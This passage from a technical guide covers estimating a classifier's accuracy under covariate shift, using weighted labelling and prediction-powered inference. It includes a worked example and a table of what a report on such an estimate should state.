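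*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled data. It draws on methods for missing data, which give more weight to examples that were less likely to be labelled. It also covers true and false positive rates, so the extended method could be used to check an OOD detector as well as a classifier.

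Like importance weighting, such weighting requires covariate shift, labelled examples of every kind of deployment input, and accurate weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best amount of correction depends on several unknowns, including how severe the shift is and how accurately one can estimate the weights.

Practitioners know the weights exactly if they choose which deployment inputs to label. Out of 1,000 inputs, 410 are flagged and 590 are not. If 100 from each group are labelled, each labelled input has a weight of 4.1 if flagged and 5.9 if not. The model is correct on 52 of the labelled flagged inputs and 92 of the labelled unflagged ones, so the weighted number of correct predictions is 4.1 × 52 + 5.9 × 92 = 756 out of 1,000, which matches the earlier estimate of 0.76.

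### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the calculation and judge its assumptions. The examples below come from the calculation with 100 flagged inputs and from the illustrative site checks.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Classifier version, cameras and dates |
| Estimate and margin | 0.73 ± 0.05, from 200 detector verdicts and 100 labels |
| Conditional accuracies | 0.91 on in-distribution data, 0.32 on shifted data |
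| Shift rate and detector | 0.30, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, and the data used to measure them |
| Proxy sets, if used | Corruptions, severities, the reason for choosing them, and the estimate at each plausible severity |
| Assumptions | In-distribution accuracy does not depend on the verdict; the shifted inputs that the detector misses are as hard as those it catches |
| Checks | Errors at all five held-out sites, including the overestimate of 14 points |
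| Gaps | No labels for unflagged inputs |
| Next review | A date, or a change such as a new camera |

The margin of ±0.05 covers only chance variation in the verdicts and labels, and is calculated as if the detector's error rates were exact. The report should state this next to the estimate, because a reader could otherwise think the margin rules out an error as large as the one at site D.
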